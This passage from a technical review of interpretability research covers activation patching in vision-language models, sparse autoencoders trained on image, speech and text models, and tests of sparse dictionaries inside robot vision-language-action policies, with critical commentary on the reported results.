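*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) uses an edited copy of the same image instead of noise, citing Zhang and Nanda's advice. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) pairs a picture of an object in an unusual colour with one of the object in its usual colour, and copies the activations at every position in one layer from the usual-colour run into the other. The model's answer then changes to the usual colour. This is weak evidence about where the model stores colour, because once every position holds the usual-colour run's activations, the later layers repeat that run's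 computation.

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, come closest to doing with images what swapping a word does with text. They studied requests whose safety depends on the picture, such as "Can I cross now?" with an image of a traffic light. They used an image generator to change one detail, then pasted only that region back into the original, leaving all other pixels identical. The edited regions covered a median of 2.65% of the image. Because the patches in the two images line up, the researchers could restore visual tokens at chosen places.

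In the earlier layers of three vision-language models, restoring the edited region's tokens, about 4–6% of all visual tokens, recovered 0.34 to 0.57 of the safety verdict. Restoring the same number of random tokens from elsewhere recovered at most 0.02. But restoring all the tokens outside the region recovered 0.30 to 0.42, although their pixels hadn't changed. Locality therefore holds only in part, because the vision encoder has spread a good deal of the evidence across the image, even though the region's tokens carry far more of it per token than those outside.

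They also tried noise on the same images, at the same relative strength as Liu and colleagues. The table compares the two methods. The handoff layer is the first layer where restoring only the last input token recovers more than half of the verdict.

| Model | Runs in which noise changed the verdict | Handoff layer, edited pairs | Handoff layer, noise | Recovery from edited region, edited pairs | Recovery from edited region, noise |
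|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16 of 84 | 44 | 45 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3-8B | 21 of 45 | 18 | 19 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25 of 69 | 26 | 24 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Noise usually didn't change the verdict, but when it did, it placed the handoff within two layers of where the edited pairs placed it. This is consistent with the 50% accuracy that Liu and colleagues report, since a model that gives the same answer to every yes-or-no question can also score 50%. It is harder to reconcile with NOTICE, where noise and image pairs pointed to different layers. The experiments differ in their models and in what they restored, and the noise columns leave out all runs where noise didn't change the verdict.

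Edited pairs therefore support more precise conclusions, but they are slow to make. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues built 60 image pairs, and the three models judged only 28, 15 and 23 of them correctly, which left few to patch. Liu and colleagues ran their noise experiment on 1,000 questions per model without editing any images.

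## Do sparse dictionaries built for language work on images and audio?

The logit lens needs a vocabulary, which images lack. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own vocabulary, a large dictionary of directions, from a model's activations. It represents each activation as a sum of a few of these directions, and researchers then try to work out what each direction stands for. They refined the method on language models and have since trained SAEs on image encoders, speech models and vision-language models.

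### From activation to dictionary

An SAE takes an activation $x$, such as the residual stream at one token, and computes a longer list of coefficients $z$. It then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

$$z = g(W^{\top}x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_d$$

The columns of $D$ are the dictionary directions, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training also sets the matrix $W$ and the vectors $b_e$ and $b_d$. The function $g$ makes most coefficients zero. In the simplest design it is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises

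$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large coefficients, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active directions and a worse reconstruction. A TopK SAE drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients. L0 is the average number of active directions per activation. Researchers call a direction together with its coefficient a feature.

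Ideally, a sparse dictionary would turn the activation at the word "Paris" into a short list such as 3 times "capital city" plus 2 times "France". This assumes that a concept is a direction, that a larger coefficient means more of the concept, and that few concepts are active at once. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, describe the reasoning behind the last assumption, which is that sparse activity would let a network store more concepts than its activations have dimensions. The list is useful only if someone can label each feature, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

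### Which concepts can an SAE isolate?

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of $g$ limits what an SAE can find. A ReLU feature is active wherever $w\cdot x + b > 0$, which is one side of a flat boundary. It can single out a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and three concepts sit at $(-1,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$. A vertical line at 2 separates $(3,0)$ from the other two, so a ReLU feature can isolate it. No straight line isolates $(1,0)$, because it lies midway between the other two and any half-plane that contains it also contains at least one of them. TopK features have more flexible regions because they compete with one another. But according to Hindupur and colleagues' analysis, they separate concepts by angle, so they can't separate $(1,0)$ from $(3,0)$,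 which lies in the same direction from the origin.

An SAE based on distance has no trouble with this example. The researchers' own design, SpaDE, gives each feature a prototype point $w_i$ and computes

$$z = \mathrm{sparsemax}(s), \qquad s_i = -\lambda\lVert x-w_i\rVert_2^2$$

Sparsemax turns the scores $s_i$ into coefficients that add up to 1, with exact zeros for low scores. If the prototypes are located at the three concepts and $\lambda$ is 1, an activation at $(1,0)$ has scores of −4, 0 and −4. Its coefficients are then 0, 1 and 0, so only the correct feature is active.

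Hindupur and colleagues ran a similar test with clusters of points at different distances from the origin. They scored features by F1, which is 1 when a feature is active on all of a concept's points and no others. ReLU features reached 1 on a cluster that a line could separate but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no line could separate, while SpaDE reached 1 on both.

Another problem with TopK is that it gives every activation the same number of directions. The researchers built five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, each spread over a different number of dimensions, from 6 to 126. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. Any $k$ large enough for the 126-dimensional cluster therefore gives the 6-dimensional one far more directions than it needs.

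These problems also occur in language models. When the researchers trained small transformers on artificial English-like sentences, different parts of speech took up different numbers of dimensions. They also cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. On DINOv2, with photographs from ten classes, SpaDE's best features matched the classes more closely than the other designs' did, and matched four of them perfectly. But this test used only 200 features, fewer than the 768 numbers in each activation, so it doesn't show how the designs compare in the very large dictionaries researchers normally use.

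### Five hundred features for one patch

Sparsity looks harder to achieve with images than with text. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for interpreting vision models, reports an L0 (the number of active features) of 12 to 74 per token for SAEs on the language model GPT-2 Small, and 500 or more per patch for SAEs on the image encoder CLIP at comparable reconstruction quality. An SAE for the encoder of the image generator Kandinsky had 122,631 active features for a single class token.

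The paper offers four possible explanations. Images may pack more information into each token than language does. A patch may be a larger unit than a piece of a word. The class token may need more features than a patch, since it covers the whole image. The training recipes come from language models and may not suit images.

Only the patch-size explanation has a simple correction. This version of CLIP turns an image into about 50 tokens, while GPT-2 reads up to 1,024, about 20 times as many. Dividing 500 by 20 gives 25, well within the GPT-2 range. A similar adjustment reduces the Kandinsky figure to 479 and then to about 120. That is still above 74, though TopK SAEs on language models work best with a $k$ of 32 to 256.

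In effect, the correction compares whole inputs. An image of 50 tokens with 500 active features each has 25,000 in total, while a full GPT-2 input of 1,024 tokens has between 12,000 and 76,000. By that measure, images aren't unusually dense. But there is no evident reason to treat one image as equivalent to 1,024 tokens of text, and a researcher interpreting one patch still has 500 features to read.

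L0 also varies widely among SAEs for images. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a dictionary of 32,000 features for DINOv2 that uses only 8 per token. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained several smaller ones:

| SAE | Encoder and layer | Features | Active per token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues | DINOv2 base, final | 32,000 | 8 | over 88% |
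| Li | DINOv2 base, 6 of 12 | 6,144 | 552 | 89.5% |
| Li | DINOv2 base, 11 of 12 | 3,072 | 76 | 95.5% |
| Li | SigLIP base, 11 of 12 | 6,144 | 223 | 90.4% |

The SAEs in the top two rows explain about the same share of the variance, one with 8 active features and the other with 552. Image SAEs therefore don't always need an L0 near 500. The two SAEs differ in layer, design, dictionary size and training data (1.4 million images against 4,000), so the table can't show which difference matters most. A low L0 also doesn't guarantee clean features. When Joseph and colleagues limited their SAEs to 64 or 128 features per token, some features still responded to several unrelated things.

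### Regions instead of directions

Fel and colleagues suspect that the problem is treating concepts as directions. Many of the dictionary directions they found in DINOv2 were similar, and some pairs, such as those for white shirts and black shirts, were opposite. If the model stored as many concepts as possible in the available space, the directions should be nearly perpendicular. Three features were active across the whole dataset and encoded whether a patch was at the left, right or bottom of the image.

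They propose the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. It starts from landmark vectors called archetypes, which come in groups. One group might contain kinds of animal, another colours and another positions in the frame. Mixing the archetypes of one group, with weights that add up to 1, gives a point in a convex region that has the archetypes as its corners. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A token is then the sum of one mixture from each of a few groups:

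$$x = \sum_{g}\sum_{j} w_{gj}\,a_{gj}, \qquad w_{gj}\ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{gj}=1$$

Here $a_{gj}$ is archetype $j$ of group $g$. Adding regions together like this is called a Minkowski sum. In practice, concepts in this view have a limit, unlike the standard view's directions, which extend forever, so no token can be more of a rabbit than the rabbit archetype.

Attention provides a theoretical argument for the hypothesis because each head outputs a weighted average of vectors and the layer adds these outputs together, as in the equation above. But the vectors a head averages come from the current image, so the argument supports separate regions for each image, while the hypothesis requires archetypes that all images share. The argument also leaves out what the feed-forward layers add to the residual stream. Language models use the same kind of attention, so the argument provides no reason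 to expect this geometry only in vision.

Fel and colleagues report three observations that they call preliminary. A straight line between two tokens soon leaves the region where real tokens lie, while a path that moves between neighbouring tokens stays close to them. When tokens were rebuilt as mixtures of archetypes, about 10 archetypes per image were enough to match the SAE's error. Archetypes that were active together formed clusters, as would be expected if they belonged to separate groups.

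The result about straight lines is ambiguous. A sum of convex regions is itself convex, so the line between two tokens that draw on the same groups should stay inside the region. A line that leaves the data is consistent with the hypothesis only if the tokens draw on different groups or if real tokens fill only part of the region. The comparison with the SAE is also uneven, because the archetypes were fitted to each image separately while the SAE used one dictionary for all images. The researchers also found that the tokens of a single image vary along only a few dimensions, so a good fit with 10 archetypes would be expected under many theories.

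Steering, which means changing an activation to change the model's behaviour, could test the hypothesis better. If the hypothesis is right, pushing a token towards "rabbit" should strengthen the concept only until the token reaches the archetype. An effect that kept growing far beyond any real activation would count against the hypothesis, as would archetypes that described one set of images well but failed on the next. A plateau alone would be weak evidence for it, since a strong enough push disrupts any model.

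The groups are hard to recover even if they exist. For example, a regular hexagon is both the sum of two triangles and the sum of three line segments, and you can't tell from its shape which sum produced it. Fel and colleagues prove that activations from a single layer are generally ambiguous in the same way. They suggest also looking at attention weights and earlier layers.

### Reading images with a dictionary made for text

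Features are also hard to label. A feature that is active on pictures of dogs might stand for dogs, for one breed or for something the dogs are doing. Fel and colleagues found features that are active only when a picture contains a rabbit, and then everywhere except on the rabbit. Anyone labelling these features from a heat map would probably write "background" and miss that they depend on the rabbit.

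The website Neuronpedia publishes labels for the text dictionaries of some language models. Visual tokens in a VLM pass through the same layers as words, so researchers can give them to a text SAE and look up the labels. Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tried this and found that visual tokens fit the text dictionary badly in the early layers, with large errors and too many active features, and align with it only in the deeper layers. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on that attempt.

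Kravets and colleagues saw the same late alignment in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It never happened in LLaMA-3.1-8B, where the visual tokens remained dense and poorly reconstructed in every layer. So not all VLMs develop late alignment.

Their method, VISTA, adds a term to the training loss. The vision encoder and the language model stay frozen, and only the projector between them learns:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(e^{l})-e^{l}\rVert_2^2$$

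$L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss on the words of the answer, $e^l$ is the vector of a visual token at layer $l$, and $M$ is the set of layers where the new term applies. With this loss, the text SAEs reconstructed visual tokens about as well as they reconstructed words, from the first layer onwards, even in LLaMA.

To see whether the labels also made sense, the researchers took the three most active features in each layer and used another model to check whether at least one of their labels described something in the image. With DINOv2 as the encoder and Gemma-2-2B as the language model, this matching rate tripled on average. The effect on standard benchmarks was mixed, with Gemma-2-2B usually doing slightly worse and LLaMA improving on most of them.

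A feature's label can fit the image as a whole but not the patch that activated it, so Kravets and colleagues checked whether the token that activated a feature most strongly lay inside the human-drawn box around the object. With Gemma-2-2B as the language model, the share inside the box was 0.927 for DINOv2, 0.702 for I-JEPA, which learns by predicting hidden parts of an image, and 0.201 for CLIP. CLIP did better with larger language models but remained far behind DINOv2. Patch tokens can hold information about the whole image, so a "cat" feature that activates on a patch of sofa may reflect information about the cat that CLIP stored there.

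### Does VISTA find alignment or create it?

VISTA's new loss term mostly creates the alignment between visual tokens and the language dictionary, rather than revealing it. The term directly rewards good reconstruction, so a low error after training isn't evidence that the alignment already existed, and in LLaMA there was none to find. VISTA's labels describe a model with a specially trained projector, so they can't be used to explain how an ordinary VLM represents the same picture. However, the loss doesn't use the labels, so the higher matching rate means that visual tokens moved to the relevant part of the dictionary, and not just to a part that is easy to reconstruct.

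The researchers also tested whether the features affect what the model writes. They subtracted a text feature's direction from the patches that showed an object, or added the direction of a different object, and asked a judge model to score the new description. A score of 2 means that the object disappeared or changed and the description gained no invented details. A score of 1 means that it worked but the description included something that wasn't in the image. The table shows averages over 100 images with Gemma-2-2B:

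| Encoder | Removal, ordinary projector | Removal, VISTA | Replacement, ordinary projector | Replacement, VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

With DINOv2, the extra loss made it possible to steer the model using text features, though about half of the removals also added invented details. In one case, the model stopped mentioning a cat and described a person on the couch instead. With CLIP, the loss made steering slightly worse.

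Kravets and colleagues report that VISTA improves on the best SAEs trained on vision alone by 35% for removal and 47% for replacement. But those SAEs used CLIP as the encoder, while VISTA's best results came from DINOv2. With CLIP, VISTA scored 0.40 for removal and 0.18 for replacement, against the best competing scores of 1.06 and 0.99, so its advantage depends on the encoder as well as the new loss.

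Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens resemble the vectors of words in context even in ordinary VLMs, which have no special alignment training. But their method only has to find the most similar vector in a large collection, while an SAE has to reconstruct the whole activation. A visual token that also contains purely visual information could match a word vector and still be reconstructed poorly by a text SAE. VISTA may push the projector to discard such information when the text dictionary has no feature for it.

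### What dictionaries trained on images can do

SAEs trained directly on images have also found recognisable concepts. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) looked for features of DINOv2 that match whole categories in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree. For each feature, they found the smallest category containing all the image classes that activated it, then measured how much of that category the feature covered.

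Across all 40 layers, 479 of 491,520 SAE features covered more than 99% of their category. Only 6 of 491,520 random directions did, and none of the encoder's own 61,440 coordinates did. The SAE count is somewhat inflated, because a feature that responds to a single class automatically has full coverage. But layer 36 alone had 90 features that fully covered a category of several classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships.

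A classifier that used the SAE's features instead of DINOv2's original output was also more accurate on some unfamiliar images. Accuracy rose from 58.2% to 61.8% on a set of deliberately difficult photographs and from 62.2% to 63.4% on sketches, but fell from 75.2% to 66.3% on paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions.

Kravets and colleagues credit Pach and colleagues (2025) with finding features in CLIP that each respond to a single concept. Steering a VLM with these features worked better than adding the difference between two average activations, a common alternative. Olson and colleagues report that in the VLM LLaVA, many of the same features were active when it defined a clock and when it described a picture of one. They took the features for the picture from the model's written response, so the overlap is little evidence about the visual tokens.

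Dictionaries can steer image generators too. Olson and colleagues made Stable Diffusion's pictures look more "elderly" or more like anime by strengthening individual features. They trained their SAE on the generator's text encoder, however, so it is a text dictionary and doesn't show transfer to image activations. The Kandinsky SAE works on the output of an image encoder, and Joseph and colleagues note that it steers generation effectively despite its 122,631 active features. Evidently, a dictionary can be useful for control even when it is far too dense for anyone to interpret.

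### Speech needs more features per concept

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper, a speech recogniser, and HuBERT, a speech model that learns by predicting hidden stretches of audio. The training data contained about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Each SAE had 6,144 features, with an average of 50 active in each 20 milliseconds of audio. That average is within the range for GPT-2, but the researchers chose it themselves. They left out a third model, the audio compressor EnCodec, because its SAE had about as many working features as the original activations had dimensions.

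Some features responded to laughter, sighing or sneezing, and one in HuBERT detected whispering with an F1 of 0.6. No single feature reliably detected breathing or animal sounds. The researchers also matched features to phonemes and report identifying the right phoneme in 92% of frames for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. This test was lenient because a frame counted as correct if any of its active features had the right label.

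Labels were again a weak point. An automatic captioning system generated a description of each feature from the clips that activated it most. For a feature that responded to the sound "ba", it produced "a man is speaking".

Concepts also seem to be spread over more features in speech than in text, though the tasks compared are very different. The researchers had to remove 1,152 features, or 19% of the dictionary, to erase the spoken letter "A" almost completely from HuBERT or Whisper activations. Recognition of the other vowels stayed good until they had removed more than 27%, so the features separate the letters to some extent. In language models, removing a few tens of features can be enough to erase a concept such as gender or occupation.

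The dictionaries were still useful for correcting a known fault in Whisper, which sometimes produces fluent sentences from recordings that contain no speech. By adjusting 100 features, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues reduced the share of such recordings that Whisper mistook for speech from 37% to 11%, on average over three datasets, compared with about 22% for a steering vector made without an SAE. The word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the strength of the adjustment almost eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

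A follow-up, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), applied the same dictionaries to a larger collection of recordings without speech. Steering reduced the rate of invented transcripts from 72.6% to 14.1% for the small Whisper model and from 86.9% to 27.3% for a large one. Both studies counted a failure whenever Whisper's confidence scores classed a recording as speech, so the figures depend on those scores rather than on people reading the transcripts.

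### Another seed, another dictionary

If a feature belongs to the model, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find it too. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues trained two SAEs on HuBERT with different random seeds. They counted a feature as shared if the other SAE had a feature such that both were active on more than half of the speech frames where either was active.

| HuBERT layer | Shared features, of 6,144 | Share |
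|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 | 7% |
| 4 | 1,768 | 29% |
| 7 | 2,930 | 48% |
| 10 | 4,295 | 70% |
| 12 | 3,164 | 51% |

The paper's summary says that over half of the features are consistent across seeds, but this is true of only two of these five layers. On recordings of environmental sounds, 30% of the features in the last layer were consistent.

Li used a stricter test on image encoders. For each sampled feature, Li found the feature in the other SAE whose direction matched best, removed each of them separately, and compared how the encoder's output changed. If $\delta$ is the change from removing the original feature and $\delta'$ the change from removing its match, the pair passes when

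$$\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\le 0.25$$

with both sums running over the test images. Only 12% of pairs passed in layer 6 of DINOv2, where the SAEs were densest. In layer 11 of SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP, the figure was 41%. Dictionary size seems to matter as well. In layer 11 of DINOv2, 41% of pairs passed with 6,144 features and 70% with half as many. The matches weren't accidental, since no pair passed when Li shuffled them.

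Language models have the same problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), whose matching method Li adopts, found that SAEs trained on the same text with different seeds learn different features. In both language and vision models, a label from one SAE may therefore describe the SAE's training run as much as the model.

Fel and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations, and they report that the resulting dictionaries are reproducible. Later work that Li cites attributed the stability of such dictionaries to how they are initialised and how stability is measured.

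## Do sparse dictionaries work in robot policies?

Researchers who train an SAE on images or speech mostly judge it by how well it reconstructs activations and whether people can label its features. A robot policy allows a stricter test: researchers can replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see whether the robot still completes its task. Some policies do almost as well as before, but others fail every time, even with an SAE that explains 99.9% of the variance in the activations.

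### From activations to movement

VLAs produce motor commands in three main ways. OpenVLA outputs seven binned numbers one at a time, as a language model generates words, so each depends on those before it. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version, uses the same kind of language model but drops the bins and predicts the numbers for the next eight steps directly, a method called regression.

Like its predecessor π0, π0.5 turns random noise into a chunk $a$ of 50 actions in ten steps. The method is called flow matching, and each step is the update

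$$a \leftarrow a + \tfrac{1}{10}\,v(a, o)$$

Here $o$ is the camera images, the instruction and the robot's state, and $v$ is a learned estimate of the direction from noise towards a plausible movement. A small transformer called the action expert computes $v$ using information from a larger vision-language backbone. Each of the action expert's 50 token positions represents one moment in the near future.

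The robot carries out some or all of these actions, takes new pictures and repeats the process. This is a closed loop, because each action changes the next input. If a robot arm moves a centimetre too far, the next image shows it in the wrong place, perhaps one that never occurred in training. A language model tested on next-word prediction is given a fixed text, so a wrong prediction doesn't change the next input. When a language model writes freely, its mistakes also become part of its input, so the difference is partly due to how the models are tested.

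*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of a task, even in systems that look harmless. The errors grow at most with the square of the length when both states and actions are discrete, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). OpenVLA sorts actions into discrete bins, but this limit doesn't apply to it because its arm still moves through continuous space.

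### Averaging over a movement

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five VLAs and, as a control, ACT, a small policy without language input. They ran over 420,000 rollouts (complete attempts at a task) and trained more than 520 SAEs. Their main results come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tabletop tasks.

They compared two ways of applying an SAE to the action tokens. The per-token version encodes each position separately. The pooled version averages the activations over all positions, encodes the average and writes the same reconstruction back to every position. The table shows the share of successful rollouts, averaged over layers:

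| Model | No SAE | Per-token SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Pooling ruins π0.5 because it removes important differences between positions. If a chunk keeps the gripper open for 30 steps and closed for 20, averaging over the chunk leaves the gripper two-fifths closed throughout, so the robot never grasps anything. The locality assumption holds here in time instead of space, and pooling discards the information that depends on it.

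Grant and colleagues stress that the pooled SAE explained over 95% of the variance. That figure seems to measure how well the SAE rebuilds the average, which it was trained to do. If so, the figure leaves out the differences between positions, and the collapse is less surprising than it sounds.

The results for X-VLA and GR00T are harder to interpret. According to the paper, all pooled results come from replacing the whole activation, but in a separate check at single layers, replacement gave success rates of only 3.3% on X-VLA and 2.0% on GR00T. Adding just the SAE's edit to the original activation gave 100% and 82%. That method keeps everything the SAE misses, so it is safer for editing features but reveals little about reconstruction quality. The evidence that averaging harms π0.5 is much stronger than the evidence that X-VLA and GR00T tolerate it.

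Some of the drop in task success with per-token SAEs comes from too few active features. In a test on two layers of π0.5, the robot succeeded in 109 of 240 rollouts with 32 active features per token and in 205 of 240 with 128. Without an SAE, it succeeded in 206 of the 240 rollouts matched to the 128-feature runs.

### High variance explained, no success

OpenVLA fails even with per-token SAEs. Grant and colleagues trained SAEs that explained 87–96% of the variance in its activations, but inserting one at any layer except the last reduced its success rate to 0%. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, got similar results with their own SAEs. Their OpenVLA policies succeeded 68.0% of the time without an SAE.

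| OpenVLA layer | Variance explained | Share of features ever active | Success with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.1% | 94.1% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| 24 | 99.8% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| 31 (last) | 99.5% | 8.0% | 34.8% |

On π0.5, their SAEs explained 96–99.7% of the variance, and success stayed above 95% at every layer they tested.

Grant and colleagues attribute the problem to OpenVLA's action bins. The model picks the highest-scoring bin, so a small error in the activation can change the choice, and the wrong bin affects the remaining tokens of the action. Jin and colleagues add that failed rollouts typically end with the arm almost still. The next image is nearly identical to the last, so the policy keeps producing the same tiny action.

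This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Choosing a neighbouring bin changes a command by less than half a percent of its range, so the errors must either be larger than one bin or build up quickly. Measuring how many bins the choices shift by would distinguish these two cases. OpenVLA-OFT works with SAEs and has no bins, but it also predicts several steps at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of binning.

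In text, variance explained was a tolerable substitute for a behavioural test because small reconstruction errors usually have small effects. Researchers can measure those effects by replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction and checking how much worse it predicts the next word. The result is an average over many separate predictions, and a slightly lower probability for the right word does little harm. A robot, however, has to complete a whole task, and a single error can ruin the attempt. If each step had a 1% chance of such an error, only about 13% of 200-step attempts would succeed.

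Variance explained also ignores how much each direction in the activation affects behavior. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one with variance 100 that affects nothing and one with variance 1 that controls the gripper. An SAE that reconstructs only the first explains 99% of the variance but loses the gripper signal. Something similar may have happened in OpenVLA, where 3% of the features were enough to explain 99.9% of the variance. OpenVLA is built on Llama 2, a text model in which Sun and colleagues found a few enormous, nearly constant values, and such values can dominate the score. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it's right, part of the problem already exists in text models.

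*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a measure that depends on the robot's actions. If $e$ is the reconstruction error and $g$ is the gradient of the recorded action's log-probability with respect to the activation, the error changes that log-probability by about $e\cdot g$. The measure averages the square of this over $N$ examples:

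$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(e\cdot g_n)^2$$

In the two-coordinate example, an error in the useless coordinate would add nothing to this measure. Training with the measure lowered the variance explained but better preserved the probabilities of the recorded actions. The measure is still a one-step approximation, so it can't replace a rollout.

Variance explained is still used to screen SAEs. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) compares its steering method with an SAE-based one and accepts any SAE that explains at least 80% of the variance on held-out data. The risk is smaller here because the SAE-based method only adds a direction from the SAE to the activation and never replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction.

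### Replaying task A in scene B

Grant and colleagues also extended activation patching to whole rollouts. They recorded a policy's activations while it completed task A, then ran it on task B in a different scene. At every step of B, they replaced the activations in layers 16 and 17 of π0.5's action expert, at all 50 action positions, with those recorded at the same step of A. They then measured whether the direction of the robot's actions was closer to that of A's actions or B's.

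π0.5 followed A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. A random direction of the same size gave 45.5%, about what guessing would give, so the content of the activations matters. The researchers conclude that the policy stores a "coordinate-bound motor program", a movement tied to fixed places in the workspace.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the score. Layers 16 and 17 are the last two of the expert's 18 layers, so the expert computes almost nothing after them. When the researchers also copied the random noise from which the chunk starts, the output matched A's action exactly. The injection therefore comes close to replaying A's motor commands, which would move the arm the same way whatever the camera shows. The scoring is also lenient. In a smaller test that injected A's recorded steps in shuffled order, 87% of episodes still counted as following A.

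Results on a real robot arm were similar. Injecting activations from one task made π0.5 perform that task instead of the requested one in all 26 trials, and in 18 of 26 when the two tasks were swapped. After the object was moved 10–15 centimetres, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials with injection, but the same policy reached for the object in its new place without injection. The activations near the output encode a movement to a location, but the whole policy can adjust that location using visual input.

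The corresponding figure for SmolVLA is 52.1%, which combines 78.6% for injection into the expert with 25.6% for injection into the backbone. The researchers attribute the 52.1% to the way SmolVLA interleaves its backbone and expert. For technical reasons, they overwrote only the output of SmolVLA's feed-forward layers and left the rest of the residual stream intact, so some of the difference from π0.5 may come from a weaker intervention. The test is uninformative about ACT because injection didn't change its output at all.

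Edits far from the output are more informative because the policy still has to combine them with the scene. When π0.5's instruction was replaced with meaningless filler and a single direction, computed from the true instruction, was added at layer 2 of the backbone, the robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes. It completed the task in 6 of 150 episodes with a random direction and 139 of 150 with the real instruction. Similar edits worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not on OpenVLA-OFT.

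### Is the feature a bowl or a place?

Suppose an SAE feature is active whenever the robot reaches for a bowl. If the bowl was always in about the same spot during training, the feature could stand for the bowl, the task of fetching it, or that spot on the table. The examples that activate it most won't show which, because all three occur together. Telling them apart requires moving the bowl, putting another object in its place, or changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same.

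This ambiguity seems to affect π0.5's behaviour as well as its labels. Grant and colleagues found that changing the object's name in the instruction did not significantly change where the arm ended up. They also cite a benchmark in which moving the objects reduced π0.5's success from 92–98% to 8–38%. The real-robot result shows that this weakness isn't universal, so researchers have to test a label on the particular policy.

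Some features appear to encode coordinates. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* describes one in π0.5 that varies with the gripper's position in space, although the policy receives joint angles, not this position, as input. The feature is active mainly at image tokens near the robot's base that the model doesn't otherwise use, so someone reading a heat map of its activations might mistake it for a "robot base" feature. Vision transformers can cause similar mistakes because they can store global information in background patches.

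Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, used a stricter rule for naming features. They chose each name from a fixed list of concepts, such as "gripper closing next", and kept it only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time when the feature was active in new episodes. They then fixed single features in OpenVLA at a high value during rollouts. For 12 of 14 movement directions, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%.

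In π0.5, the same test moved the arm the wrong way. Strengthening the feature named for movement along +x reduced the share of steps with that movement from 36% to 6%, while strengthening random features gave 48%. The feature predicts the movement correctly, so a name can be reliable for monitoring a policy but misleading for steering it.

### Ranking features by events

A robot's output contains no words that could suggest a label for a feature, so Jin and colleagues start from the robot's movement. A program reduces the gripper's path to a few key points, chosen so that straight lines between them stay close to the real path. The researchers group similar moments, such as grasps or releases, and rank each feature by how sharply its activation changes at those moments.

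In OpenVLA's last layer, switching off one of the top five features by event ranking reduced the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average. Switching off features chosen for high average activity reduced it by only about four percentage points, and switching off random features had no effect. In π0.5's action expert, almost any highly ranked feature was essential regardless of the ranking method, so event ranking offered no advantage there.

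Suppressing the features in OpenVLA reduced success by 17.8 points on the task that had supplied the event and by 17.3 points on another, so they weren't specific to the first task and probably serve general functions such as reaching or grasping. When the researchers trained new SAEs with different seeds, at most two of the top five features matched. A gentler test changed the SAE feature and other directions by the same amount, and none of the edits clearly affected OpenVLA.

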